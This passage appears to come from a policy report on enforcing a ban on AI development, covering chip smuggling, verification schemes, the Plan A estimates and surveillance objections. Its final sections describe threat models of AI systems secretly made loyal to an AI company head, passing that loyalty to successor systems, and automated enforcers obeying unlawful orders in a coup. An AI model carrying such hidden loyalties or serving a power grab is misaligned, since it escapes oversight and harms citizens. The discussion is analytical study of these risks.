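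A policy disagreement seems to have caused the delay. The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that his department had pressed for months to blacklist Megaspeed but that Commerce controlled the decision. President Trump acknowledged that Bessent and Lutnick disagreed about how strictly to close off China's access to chips in foreign data centres, and called both positions acceptable, according to El País's *EE.UU. abre una causa penal contra Megaspeed por la venta ilegal*. Even an honest investigator can achieve nothing if the government has not decided whether to enforce the rule.

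Nvidia's part in the case raises a different problem, a conflict of interest similar to that of Gujarat's auditors, because the company was both selling chips to customers and checking what they did with them. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has admitted a relationship with Megaspeed's founder, Alice Huang, whom some American officials reportedly suspect of working for Chinese intelligence. China denies this, and investigators had reached no conclusion by mid-November. Jensen Huang has told Congress that Nvidia sold no restricted chips to customers it believed were diverting them. The Straits Times' *US Department of Justice sent Nvidia subpoenas for help* reports that prosecutors regard Nvidia as a witness and not a target.

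### Why there may have been no bribes

Smugglers could afford to bribe people. Epoch AI notes that chips may sell in China for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price. Even at the lower price, the markup on $510 million of servers would be $255 million, more than the bureau's budget for fiscal 2024.

The cases suggest that smugglers seldom needed an official's help, which may explain the lack of any bribery charge. Until November 2026 an exporter could send advanced chips to Malaysia or Singapore without a licence, so there was often no official to bribe. False papers and a rented warehouse were also cheaper than a bribe, and did not require the smuggler to trust a stranger who might report the offer. The lack of charges could also mean that American export officers are hard to corrupt, or that investigators have missed the bribes.

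Better pay and stricter anti-corruption rules would therefore have done little to stop the schemes that prosecutors describe. More inspectors might have helped, especially if they had visited soon after delivery. But they would not have got Megaspeed onto the blacklist, because officers had already found suspicious activity and were waiting for their superiors.

Enforcement also depends on foreign governments, because American agents cannot search a warehouse in another country without its permission. Singapore helped them inspect Megaspeed. Malaysia announced in March 2025 that it would tighten its rules on Nvidia chips, after Washington asked it to monitor every shipment (Fortune, 2025). China has no reason to help. Selling the chips there is legal, so a Chinese engineer who recognised a smuggled server would have no crime to report to the local police.

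Frequent changes to the rules also made enforcement harder. In May 2025 the Commerce Department abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for chip exports to almost every country. Eighteen months later it required licences for exports to several of the countries through which smugglers had allegedly been sending chips. A freight worker in Kuala Lumpur could reasonably have lost track of which shipments were illegal. Restrictions can also create the demand that smugglers serve. Epoch AI cites a Financial Times report that more than $1 billion of chips reached China illegally during the roughly three-month H20 ban.

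An international ban on AI development could, in one respect, be easier to enforce than these controls. Chinese dealers can advertise restricted chips openly, and C4ADS found at least 56 of them in the purchasing records of universities and research institutes. If China joined a ban and meant to keep it, those sellers and buyers would have to hide from their own police, and any customer could inform on a dealer.

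But a ban would also have to work much better than export controls do. The United States uses the controls to stay ahead of China, and it can do that even if 3 percent of the world's chips end up in the wrong country. A ban meant to prevent every dangerous project could not allow that, because 660,000 H100s would fill more than 41,000 clusters at MIRI's limit of 16 chips. Plan A aims to trace 98.5 percent of existing chips, but a great many chips already have false paperwork.

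## Technical assessments of finding a hidden AI project

A government that banned AI development now would not know where all the chips were, because smugglers have already moved hundreds of thousands of them under false papers. It would have to find the missing chips, and the people using them, before they produced anything dangerous. Several groups of researchers have tried to estimate how well it could do this. Their numbers are educated guesses, because nobody has tested their schemes against a real covert project. Some of the researchers also work for organisations that want a ban.

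### What a covert project needs

A covert AI project needs chips, electricity, buildings, skilled people and money. How visible these are depends mostly on the project's size. The table shows what different numbers of H100s would cost at 2025 prices, how much power they would draw (at about 1.4 kilowatts each, including cooling) and how much training they could do in 23 days at half their peak speed.

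| H100s | Cost | Power | Training in 23 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | $250,000 | 11 kilowatts | 8 × 10²¹ FLOP |
| 1,000 | $31 million | 1.4 megawatts | 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 100,000 | $3.1 billion | 140 megawatts | 10²⁶ FLOP |
| 1.5 million | $47 billion | 2,100 megawatts | 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP |

Eight chips fit in one server, which draws about as much power as a few electric ovens. A thousand chips, enough to reach MIRI's limit for a training run in those 23 days, would need a strong electricity supply, but many legitimate businesses have one. Running 1.5 million chips would use as much power as two nuclear reactors produce. Newer chips do more work per watt and per dollar, so a given amount of training will take less power and money.

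Satellites help only with the largest projects. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes satellite imagery as an independent check on public lists of data centres, which vary in completeness and accuracy. An image can show a large data centre, but not whether its chips are training a forbidden model.

Sales and spending also leave records, but outsiders can draw only rough conclusions from them. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that the whole country has about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, but acknowledges that its method involves a lot of guessing. A 20 percent error would be 560,000 H100-equivalents, enough for a very large secret project.

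### Ideas that need only eight chips

Research can be much harder to detect than training. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) examined the new methods behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Scher (2026) reports in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that Barnett found developers had worked out about half of these methods with less computing power than eight H100s provide, or with roughly 10²¹ FLOP in total.

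The chip and training limits in MIRI's draft agreement are set above this scale, so inspectors who enforced them perfectly could still miss the experiments behind half of the methods in Barnett's study. The draft's lead author, Scher, knows of no technique that could reliably find every cluster of this size in the world.

But Barnett counts a minor trick the same as a breakthrough. Scher cites other research finding that several of the most important innovations work differently at large and small scales. People in the industry also report that many ideas that do well in small experiments fail in large ones. A covert group with eight chips could collect promising ideas, but it would struggle to learn which of them improved a frontier model.

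Scher suggests that inspectors could review the code for training on large, monitored clusters and look for methods that nobody had published before the ban. This could expose a group that had tested its ideas in secret, because the group would want to use such a cluster to train its final model. The review would not stop a group that had its own large hidden cluster, but that group would have to hide far more than one server.

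### Twenty-eight mechanisms

Scher lists 28 ways of checking whether people are obeying restrictions on AI research. Twelve apply to declared organisations such as OpenAI, and include resident auditors and automated code review. Five concern the use of chips that inspectors already know about, and three aim to stop dangerous models and methods from spreading. Only eight are meant for covert projects:

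- whistleblower channels
- spying on known high-risk people and organisations
- intelligence searches for unknown ones
- interviews with researchers and officials
- international search warrants
- public orders from leaders to obey the ban
- lie detection
- sting operations

Scher thinks whistleblowers and intelligence gathering would probably work best against covert projects, partly because the alternatives are poor. He does not estimate how often they would succeed. Chips and data centres are the only things AI research needs that have a notable physical footprint, and it needs relatively few chips. He therefore thinks such research would be harder to detect than past weapons programmes.

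The effectiveness of methods that rely on people depends on how many people there are to watch. Scher estimates between thousands, if only the technical staff of frontier AI companies count, and tens of millions, if every software engineer and chip company employee does. He considers tens of thousands a reasonable figure. If two inspectors spent two hours a year interviewing each of 30,000 people, the work would require about 70 full-time inspectors, which an international agency could easily afford. The same interviews for 10 million people would require about 24,000 inspectors.

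Interviews help only if inspectors can recognise a lie. American intelligence agencies give their staff polygraph tests, but Scher notes that scientists have not established that these tests are reliable for screening. Suppose 10 of the 30,000 researchers are breaking the ban, and a test catches eight of them but also flags a tenth of the innocent. Investigators would then have about 3,000 innocent suspects and eight guilty ones. They could use the results to decide where to look next, but not to accuse anyone.

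A ban would also discourage many researchers before anyone investigated them. Scher guesses that total effort on frontier AI research would fall to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level. He calls the figure speculative and says it depends on whether people expect the authorities to enforce the law. The online answers to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* give a much more optimistic guess of 0.1 percent, although that figure measures the number of people rather than their effort.

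One to 10 percent of the effort of 30,000 researchers is equivalent to 300 to 3,000 people working full-time. If these people were academics working alone, Scher would expect slow progress, if any, unless one of them found a fundamentally new approach. But if most of them worked for one government, they could easily staff a frontier project. A fall in total effort is therefore less reassuring than it looks, because the people most likely to continue are those backed by a state, who are also the hardest to catch.

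### Checks on large data centres

Other assessments sound more confident because they deal with much larger projects. Baker and colleagues limit their report to rules on thousands of chips running for several months, so their findings do not apply to a researcher with a single server. Two thousand H100s running for three months at half speed would perform about 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, eight times MIRI's limit.

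Baker and colleagues divide the task into checking declared computing and making sure that no undeclared computing exists. The second part requires inspectors to account for everything that known data centres do and to rule out hidden ones. Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of checks. The three technical layers use security features inside the chips, devices that read the traffic between chips, and sensors that measure quantities such as power use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence.

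They think each layer could verify an agreement on its own if governments built it fully. The technical layers still need considerable research, and until that is done a determined state could probably get around them. The personnel layers would need relatively little preparation, but the success of whistleblower programmes would depend on the number of accomplices and their loyalty.

Six independent layers would be very hard to evade, but fewer would help against a hidden site. Chips smuggled years before the agreement would have no monitoring devices attached, so governments would depend mainly on people to find them. If whistleblowers, interviews and spies each had an independent 50 percent chance of exposing a project, at least one would succeed 88 percent of the time. But their chances are not fully independent, because a government that chose loyal staff and watched them closely would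 weaken all three.

An Oxford report from the same month, *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, 2025), reaches a similar conclusion. Harack finds workable ways to verify some agreements but expects both technical and political barriers for others. Detailed rules on mobile devices that use AI, especially weapons, look particularly hard to agree on. Harack recommends investing in verification early, because cheaper and more secure methods could make governments more willing to sign.

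Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, advise governments to track chips from the factory rather than rely on spotting secret data centres, partly because developers can increasingly train one model across several sites. They warn that developers could combine groups of around 5,000 chips for a large training run, so inspectors might have to monitor fairly small data centres as well.

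Tracking works best for chips that have not yet been made. For existing chips, governments would need owners to declare their holdings and then inspectors to count them. Any chip missing from that first count could stay missing, so governments would benefit from starting the count before a ban looked likely.

### The Plan A estimate

The AI Futures Project has made the most detailed attempt to estimate how much a government could hide. Its model supports Plan A, under which the United States and China would audit each other's data centres. The team imagines that the Chinese government competently diverts chips, beginning one year before the deal starts, and that the United States competently carries out the plan's policies.

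The AI Futures Project team estimates that China could obtain between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing power (an 80 percent interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation, according to a commenter on the follow-up post to the team's *Plan A*. The median was about 1.5 million H100-equivalents when the commenter wrote. A member of the team replied that this number does not yet account for the chance that somebody later finds a hidden project.

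"Unambiguous" is a high standard. American officials suspected Megaspeed for almost two years before they restricted its purchases, and a government that wanted to preserve a treaty might be just as slow to act on suspicion.

*What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026), a Japanese consultant's guide to the plan, describes how the search would work. Companies that had bought more than 10,000 H100-equivalents would declare them first. Within a year, the authorities would account for the holdings of every company with more than 0.001 percent of the world's computing power, or about 2,800 H100-equivalents. In the scenario, they cannot trace about 1 percent of sales to a final location, mostly because smugglers kept no customer records or owners had retired the chips. Analysts later find half of the untraced chips in satellite images. To find the rest, both governments offer cash and an amnesty to anyone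 who comes forward.

A company could hold 2,800 chips without reaching that threshold, 175 times as many as MIRI would allow outside monitored sites. Plan A can tolerate this because it lets legal AI development continue and aims to keep hidden projects far behind it. A complete ban has to stop a hidden project from reaching a dangerous level at all.

How far behind a hidden project would be depends on how much a shortage of chips slows its research. The AI Futures Project estimates that with a tenth of the computing power, an intelligence explosion (a period in which AI systems rapidly build better AI systems) would take about six times as long, with an 80 percent interval of 3.5 to 8 times.

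Hamamoto reports that one of the plan's authors thinks an unrestrained race would take about a year to go from AI that can automate programming to AI capable of taking over. For a rough calculation, suppose the racers used half of the world's computing power for research and a covert project had 0.5 percent of the world's total. The project would have a hundredth of the racers' computing power, which is two tenfold reductions. If each reduction made the process six times slower, one year would become 36. Using the ends of the team's interval for the slowdown gives a range of about 12 to 64 years.

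If the project instead had 1.4 percent of the world's computing power, and each tenfold reduction in computing power slowed it by a factor of only 3.5, it would need about seven years. The team's own model is more complicated and, according to Astral Codex Ten, gives an answer of somewhere over a decade. The simple calculation probably overestimates the time a covert project would need, because the project could also use ideas from legal research, which Plan A requires companies to publish.

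Members of the AI Futures Project had different intuitions about covert projects while they were writing, and the team still reports "substantial uncertainty". Most of the doubt about the sixfold figure comes from not knowing how fast AI software is improving today. The team also does not know how soon governments could tell whether they can prevent the theft of a trained model. A thief would skip the slow work of training, so the shortage of chips would matter less. Finally, the team wants better bounds on how much a project could gain by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a better one.

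### What the critics say

The plan's critics disagree about whether a hidden project of this size would matter. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* announcement would prefer to destroy many of the existing chips and the factories and machines that make them. He thinks spies would have a better than 70 percent chance of discovering a covert project, and that other countries would probably then bomb it. He also says chips mostly break after about five years. If so, a project that needed a decade would have to keep obtaining new ones, giving the authorities more chances to catch it.

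A member of the team answered that a covert project with 100,000 chips would matter more if everyone else had stopped than it would under Plan A. In Hamamoto's account, legal computing power under Plan A would reach 60 billion H100-equivalents by 2034, so even 1.5 million hidden chips would be only 0.0025 percent of the total. If everyone else had stopped, the same 100,000-chip project could keep improving its algorithms until it led the world.

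The critic replied that a covert project would also have more to seize in a world full of data centres and robots. If the project secretly built a smarter AI, it could run it on part of the legal computing power. Tom Davidson, another critic cited in the follow-up post, calls this extra computing power "dry tinder" because companies could quickly turn it to dangerous research if the agreement collapsed.

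People also disagree about whether a government would try to cheat. The critic who wants to destroy the chips expects that any government frightened enough to sign would be too frightened to cheat. Another commenter objects that, whatever the limit, each side could still gain an advantage by building an AI slightly more powerful than the treaty allows. Soviet leaders kept expanding their biological weapons programme after signing the treaty against it, which supports the second view. But the comparison is imperfect, because they did not fear losing control of those weapons in the way a government might fear losing control of AI.

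The sharpest disagreement is about algorithms. One commenter thinks researchers will probably discover a method efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware, which would make limits on giant data centres of little use. Another replies that about 90 percent of progress in algorithms depends on scale, but gives no source. If that is right, hidden projects will remain slow for a long time. Astral Codex Ten accepts that agreements of this kind become impossible once someone can train a dangerous AI on hardware that a university might own, because anyone could be hiding a few machines. The post treats this as a reason to finish the plan within a few decades.

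### Fewer researchers, fewer informers

The argument for relying on informers starts from the premise that a dangerous project needs many people. AI companies are trying to automate their own researchers' work, and if they succeed, a covert project could run with fewer people.

Company figures from 2026 suggest that AI is quickly taking on more AI research, although people are still closely involved. In a September post, Anthropic said that its Claude models led 26 percent of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 percent in February. People supervised the work, and Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced an "automated research intern" that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still choose the research priorities. According to Help Net Security, more than half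 of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human intervention.

Outside researchers have found clearer limits on what AI systems can do in research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave AI systems the research questions from two unpublished papers. The systems did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. Two cases are limited evidence, but they suggest that a covert project might not need many engineers and would still need people who can tell good research from bad.

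None of these figures measures how many people a project could do without. A company may use automation to do more research with the same staff, whereas a covert project could use it to employ fewer people. Even a core team of 150, the upper limit David Luan suggested, has only about a 17 percent chance of exposing a project within five years at Grimes's highest leak rate. For 15 insiders the chance is about 2 percent, or about 1 percent if automation also halved the time they needed.

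A smaller team would also be easier to vet for loyalty. A covert AI project would still need a few senior people, the kind who most often exposed secret weapons programmes. But if it needed only five, its organisers could pick the five they trusted most and watch them constantly.

Automating research would have less effect on a project's other staff. AI systems that do research need chips, which somebody must buy, install, power and guard. A project with 100,000 chips would still need builders and technicians, some of whom could recognise an undeclared data centre. If 50 AI systems replaced 50 researchers, the project would lose most of the people who understood the forbidden algorithm but keep those who knew about the building. A chip limit would therefore keep more of its potential informers than a research ban would.

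This works only if the project needs a lot of chips. Scher points out that running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training it, and that copying one is trivial. Smaller models can run on consumer hardware. He therefore considers secret data centres the hardest problem for any research ban. Today a covert group needs both experts and computing power for most AI research, but once AI systems can do the research, it will need only the computing power.

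Governments could try to stop capable research models from spreading. One rule Scher suggests as an example would limit code to 5 percent of a model's training data and require the model to score below a threshold on tests of AI research ability. But nobody can yet prove that a model lacks an ability, because better prompting or further training may bring it out. The rule would also come too late for models that people have already downloaded.

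Automation would make declared companies easier to watch. Inspectors can record everything that goes into and comes out of an AI system, and a second system can search those records for forbidden research. A company doing banned research with human employees might keep it out of the records altogether, whereas AI systems on monitored chips would leave a complete log. As Scher notes, monitoring AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people as closely, though a government could still misuse the records of what customers ask. Developers might also train AI systems to refuse research that breaks an agreement. Scher and Thiergart thought this was probably feasible for 2024 systems with a few years of work, but perhaps extremely difficult for more advanced ones.

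None of this helps with chips that the inspectors don't know about. Automation would therefore make a known company easier to police and a well-hidden group harder to find.

### How much doubt a treaty can bear

A government could know the exact chance of catching a covert project and still not know whether that chance was good enough. American, British and Soviet diplomats faced the same problem when they tried to ban nuclear tests.

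In the summer of 1958, scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva and agreed that a network of about 170 monitoring stations could usually tell an underground explosion above roughly five kilotons from an earthquake. Within months, new American data suggested that many more earthquakes would look like explosions than the Geneva scientists had thought. Only an on-site inspection could settle such cases. The United States at first wanted about 20 inspections a year on Soviet territory, the same number that the treaty text in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* allows for each country. By early 1963 it had lowered its demand to seven, but the Soviet Union, which suspected that inspectors would spy, would accept no more than three.

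Suppose there were 100 unexplained tremors a year, ten of them secret tests, and inspectors chose their sites at random. They would have a 53 percent chance of reaching at least one test site with seven visits, and a 27 percent chance with three. Seismologists could supply numbers like these, but they could not say whether 27 percent was enough, because that depended on how much a few secret tests would help the Soviet Union, how far a smaller chance of being caught would deter it, and how dangerous it was to have no treaty.

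In August 1963 the three governments left underground tests out of the treaty and dropped inspections. They banned only tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which other countries could detect from outside. The treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout but did not stop the arms race, and both superpowers carried out more tests after it than before.

Monitoring had improved enormously by 1999, but the argument continued. The United States had signed a treaty banning all nuclear tests, but the Senate refused to ratify it that year. Some opponents argued that small tests could still escape detection.

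Governments could ban large AI training runs, which they have some chance of detecting, and allow small experiments, much as the 1963 test ban treaty allowed underground nuclear tests. For a few years this might provide most of the safety of a full ban with much less intrusion. But small experiments can reduce the number of chips that the next dangerous model needs, which would make it easier to hide. Underground tests had no such effect on later bombs.

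A right to inspect also has little value if governments are unwilling to use it. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention may demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member's territory, and the host has no right to refuse. Scher points out that no country has ever demanded one.

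## The objection that the enforcing state is itself a danger

To enforce a ban on AI development, a state would have to know who owns the chips and what the data centres are running. Under the stricter proposals, it would also track researchers. Critics worry that a state with these powers would be more dangerous than the projects it was trying to stop. Hiring honest officials wouldn't answer this objection, because they could still carry out bad orders.

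The objection combines four claims, and each could be true without the others:

- The state will turn the surveillance it needs for the ban to other uses.
- Whoever polices AI will end up controlling it.
- The state will exempt itself and run the forbidden project.
- A tyranny with these tools could be permanent.

### The case for extreme policing

The best-known argument for accepting the danger is in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. A "black ball" is a technology that would almost certainly destroy civilisation unless the world changed how it governed itself. One example would be a nuclear bomb that anyone could make from glass, metal and batteries. If one person in a million wanted to use such a bomb and did not fear punishment, that would be about 8,000 people worldwide.

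Deterring most of these people would reduce the risk surprisingly little. Nobody knows whether destroying civilisation would take one such person or a million. If every order of magnitude in between is equally likely, halving a group of a million removes only about 5 percent of the risk (Bostrom suggests 5 or 10 percent). Deterring 99.9 percent of them, the share guessed for a research ban in the online answers to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would remove only half.

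Bostrom thinks that some technologies might require the police to stop nearly every attempt to misuse them in advance. He imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everybody has to wear a tag with cameras and microphones. AI programs would classify each person's activity and pass anything suspicious to an officer, who could send a drone or the police. He estimates that watching the whole world would cost $140 per person a year, or less than 1 percent of world GDP. He expects that if a few cities were destroyed, people would accept even cruder measures, such as locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter.

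Bostrom's argument supports watching everybody only if almost anybody could cause the disaster. Frontier AI projects still need thousands of chips, which puts them closer to another scenario he describes, where a few powerful actors have an incentive to take a terrible risk, such as racing to build superintelligence. He looks to stronger global governance to address that kind of danger, and he thinks domestic surveillance could just as easily make conflict between states worse. His argument for universal monitoring would apply to AI only once somebody could build a dangerous system with a few ordinary computers.

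Bostrom also gives no overall verdict. He lists serious drawbacks, including help for despots and the loss of privacy for people with unpopular beliefs. He calls a surveillance system that a government builds but leaves mostly unused "turnkey totalitarianism". As one safeguard, he suggests requiring several independent parties to consent before the system can operate, and showing each official only the information they need. He does not say how likely this is to work.

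### Registering factories and searching homes

The objection came up constantly in 2026 in discussions of Plan A. In Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the plan's text, replies that the plan's rules are fairly ordinary. Chip factories, their customers and data centres would register with the government and accept inspections. Buyers would need permission to resell chips. Data centres would have to resist cyberattacks, publish the size of their training runs and prove that they were running the code they claimed. Eventually, either government could halt the chips remotely.

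Alexander compares this with American rules on prescription drugs such as Xanax and Adderall. Drug manufacturers and pharmacies also register and accept inspections, yet a month's supply of Xanax costs about $14. The rules annoy doctors and patients and occasionally cause shortages, but they have not created a police state. He estimates that Plan A would move the chip industry from about the 50th percentile of American industries for regulatory burden to the 95th.

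He concedes that this heavier regulation is a drawback, and names two others. Governments might have to tax consumer hardware for a while. After 2030, big companies could no longer train new open-weight models, which anyone can download and run privately.

The comparison works well for factories and large data centres, but drug policy also includes a counterexample. Alexander himself mentions that the ban on cocaine led to no-knock raids, street searches and violent cartels. Police can inspect a licensed pharmacy at its registered address, but almost anyone might be a cocaine dealer, so police search innocent people too. Chip controls would resemble the pharmacy rules as long as the chips stayed in registered buildings. A hunt for the hundreds of thousands of chips that smugglers have probably moved already could be more like the war on drugs. Even the pharmacy rules put ordinary people under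 some surveillance, since each sale goes into a database that every doctor in the state can consult.

Home computers are a harder case. Alexander notes that an H100 costs about $40,000, so a cheaper machine cannot contain one. The largest successful training run on geographically scattered chips reached only about 0.1 percent of frontier scale. Plan A estimates that training a frontier model on consumer devices would take 5 to 10 percent of the world's phones and computers, which nobody could organise in secret.

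But Plan A suggests that if production of consumer hardware seemed likely to double, governments might have to cap and tax it, or make manufacturers redesign their chips so that the chips could not train AI. Alexander thinks this may never be necessary without an AI-driven economic boom. Yet by his own figures, ordinary growth would double production by the mid-2030s.

Some readers of Astral Codex Ten found this more alarming than he did. One runs old server hardware at home, because it gets cheap as newer models replace it, and fears having to register it. This reader especially objects to chips that control what their owner can run. Another doubts that engineers could design a chip that handles graphics but not AI, since both rely on the same basic mathematics. A defender of the plan answers that AI chips are already specialised enough for lawmakers to distinguish them from other chips,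 and that training a model without them would cost about ten times as much.

Another reader predicts that the rules would keep expanding. Chip makers would design products just below the legal limit, those products would become the cheapest way to train AI, and regulators would respond with a much broader rule. A defender had argued that laws draw arbitrary lines all the time, as when American food inspectors tolerate three rodent hairs in 100 grams of apple butter but not four. The critic replied that nobody pays extra for apple butter with more hair, whereas chip makers can earn money from every bit of performance the law allows.

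American restrictions on Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to comply with earlier export rules, partly support this prediction. But the government soon allowed sales again, so such rules can also become narrower.

Better algorithms would increase the pressure to expand the rules. If the computing power needed to reach a given capability keeps falling threefold each year, MIRI's limit of 16 H100s would have to fall below one chip within three years to stop people from training the same models. MIRI would try to avoid this by restricting research into more efficient training. A government may therefore have to choose between watching researchers now and watching ever smaller computers later.

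### Reading what people ask an AI

Inspectors who monitor what a data centre runs might also be able to read people's private conversations with AI systems. In the forum post *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critic of the AI Futures Project argues that Plan A would make this easy, because optical taps in data centres would give governments physical access to almost everything people ask an AI and everything it answers. The project expects nearly the whole economy to run on AI by then, so this could include business plans, engineering designs and election strategies.

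Plan A includes a privacy rule called zero data retention, under which companies do not store consumers' conversations. But the critic points out that the rule would fully cover at most 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide. Another 100 million would have partial protection, and up to 100 billion would have none. Full protection would cover about a millionth of the permitted computing power, though it might cover a larger share of private conversations, because much of the remaining computing power would presumably do industrial work. The critic's other complaint, which is harder to answer, is that Plan A has elaborate arrangements to stop either government from leaving the deal but none to make them respect the privacy rule.

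A member of the AI Futures Project replied that the plan would still work reasonably well with much more private use and without the ban on open-weight models. He thinks only one of the alternative plans his group has described could plausibly be less worrying on surveillance. He argues that the others would leave fewer companies at the frontier and give the public less information about how those companies train AI.

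Alexander adds that companies already monitor conversations. Before a mass shooting in Canada in February 2026, OpenAI had banned the killer's account over posts about gun violence. About a dozen employees had debated whether to alert the police, and the company's leaders decided not to. Plan A would therefore start from a world with little privacy, but it could still reduce that privacy further. At present, a government that wants a conversation generally has to ask the company for it and give a reason, whereas a tap could let it read the conversation without asking anybody.

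### Rules for firms and rules for people

The surveillance objection is much stronger against some rules than others, as the table shows.

| Rule | Whom the state watches | What it could misuse | Force of the objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration of chip factories and large data centres | Companies and their staff | Records of who owns chips and where they are | Fairly weak |
| Monitoring of what data centres run | Potentially everyone who uses AI | Private questions, trade secrets, political plans | Strong if inspectors can read the content |
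| Limits on small clusters and home computers | Anyone with a powerful machine | Records of what people own and run at home | Strong |
| Restrictions on research | Tens of thousands of researchers, perhaps millions of engineers | Ideas, friendships, jobs and travel | Strong |

A research ban is especially intrusive because the evidence of a crime may be a conversation or a notebook. The police would have to examine what people say and write, and perhaps whom they meet. The treaty text in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* already calls for monitoring where former researchers work and live. A government could easily extend that monitoring to scientists who criticised it, whereas a list of data centres would be little help against critics other than those who owned one.

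One reader of Astral Codex Ten uses a similar distinction to reject the comparison with nuclear controls. Enriching uranium for bombs or power stations takes industrial-scale technology that is easy to tell apart from any consumer product. The reader argues that AI chips are just better versions of things that billions of people own. A large data centre is still easy to distinguish from a games console, so this argument is much stronger against rules for small machines.

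### Who would control AI?

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a Forethought report by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, argues that people who control AI could use it to take control of a country. A dictator today still depends on soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. AI systems that could do all their jobs would remove that limit. The report considers future systems that outperform the best human experts at tasks such as hacking, weapons design and political strategy, and describes three ways a small group could use them to seize power.

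A leader could openly demand AI systems that obey them above everyone else. A president, for example, might insist on this as commander-in-chief while the army was replacing soldiers with robots. The head of an AI company could instead secretly make its systems loyal to them personally, then order those systems to build the same loyalty into their successors, including some that the army later bought. A few people with sole access to AI far better than anyone else's could also use it to hack into the army's machines or build their own weapons.

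A plotter would not need to automate the whole army. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, and some took only a few battalions because other forces did not intervene.

A ban on AI development would make such a coup easier if the state enforced it by moving all advanced AI into one government project. Forethought advises governments to avoid this unless they need it to reduce other risks. A limit that also bound the government would make a coup harder, because nobody would have the AI it requires.

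Plan A would allow advanced AI but try to spread it around, partly by making companies publish their research. According to Alexander, Plan A predicts that by 2035 about ten companies in three to six countries would each have at least a quarter as much computing power as the leader. He is less optimistic, because a government could adopt the plan's ban on open-weight models but drop its publication requirement.

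A commenter on the forum post made this worry more general, arguing that any plan to limit AI without concentrating power has a similar version that also gives power to whoever carries it out, and that those people will prefer that version. The AI Futures Project member replied that concentration is a matter of degree, and that several governments, some of them democratic, would be far better than one global dictator. That seems right, but it leaves open how citizens would hold their governments to the version that concentrates power less.

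Plan A would also let the United States and China cripple each other's computing by switching off chips, though either country would lose its own computing by doing so. The forum critic objects that the plan has no procedure for settling disputes short of this. In one scene of the scenario, the two presidents argue about a risky new training method, shout, threaten each other and finally agree to ban it. A country that relied less on AI chips might decide it would gain by shutting down everyone's. Experts would also probably disagree about whether a new AI system was dangerous, whereas radar can show that somebody has launched a missile. The plan's defender answers that even a loose arrangement would be better than none.

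Officials would also have to interpret what the inspectors found. The plan's list of possible failures includes regulators deferring to the companies they oversee, decision-makers underestimating risks because they want to succeed, and a leader racing ahead and daring others to stop him. A government that wanted to be too strict could also exploit ambiguous evidence, for example by treating a bookkeeping error as a violation and closing a political opponent's data centre.

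But unrestricted development may also concentrate power. Alexander expects one company to win the present race and then either share power with its government or fight it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that a leading company or country could make a temporary advantage permanent, for example by filing enormous numbers of patents or shaping regulations in its favour. In a scenario from *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a company executive and a few trusted researchers use an unreleased AI system to gain power for themselves, which could end in a coup against an elected government.

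These are predictions, and nobody has observed such a takeover. But they make a ban that leaves advanced AI with one agency look worse than a race among several companies. A cap that keeps ten companies roughly level may look better than that race.

### Enforcers that can't be bribed

A government could try to prevent corruption by replacing inspectors with AI systems. An AI inspector does not need money, now or in retirement, so it has no financial reason to take a bribe. It could also check every record in a data centre, where a human might check a few.

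The same machine might also be unable to refuse an unlawful order. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes two ways police and soldiers restrain a government. Rulers cannot antagonise them too much or badly harm the communities they come from, and individuals or whole units can refuse to obey. Automating their work would weaken both restraints.

Suppose an unlawful order requires 1,000 officers, and each has a 1 percent chance of refusing it and exposing it. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them obey is only about 0.004 percent. Real officers influence each other, so the chance is higher, but a government still has to worry about a few brave individuals. If 1,000 copies of one AI system replaced the officers, the copies would probably all make the same choice, so even if the system had a 90 percent chance of refusing, there would be about a 10 percent chance that every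 copy obeyed.

AI enforcers would also remove a limit on ordinary policing. Governments have many legal powers they rarely use because they lack the staff. Few would hire the 24,000 inspectors needed to interview 10 million engineers and chip workers every year, for instance, but AI could do the interviews cheaply. Forethought warns that leaders could then enforce neglected laws selectively against their opponents.

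Developers could train AI enforcers to refuse illegal orders, and the AIs might refuse more reliably than frightened soldiers would. But deciding which orders are illegal is difficult. In a constitutional crisis, the president and the courts may disagree about the law, and a leader with a good AI adviser could write a persuasive justification for an order. Armed forces may also be reluctant to buy weapons that can refuse their commanders' orders.

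Forethought recommends that governments buy military AI from several independent suppliers and never let one person command enough of it to stage a coup. If an order needed three systems, each with an independent 50 percent chance of refusing, all three would obey one time in eight. But if the suppliers had all used the same leading AI to help build their systems, the three might share a hidden loyalty.

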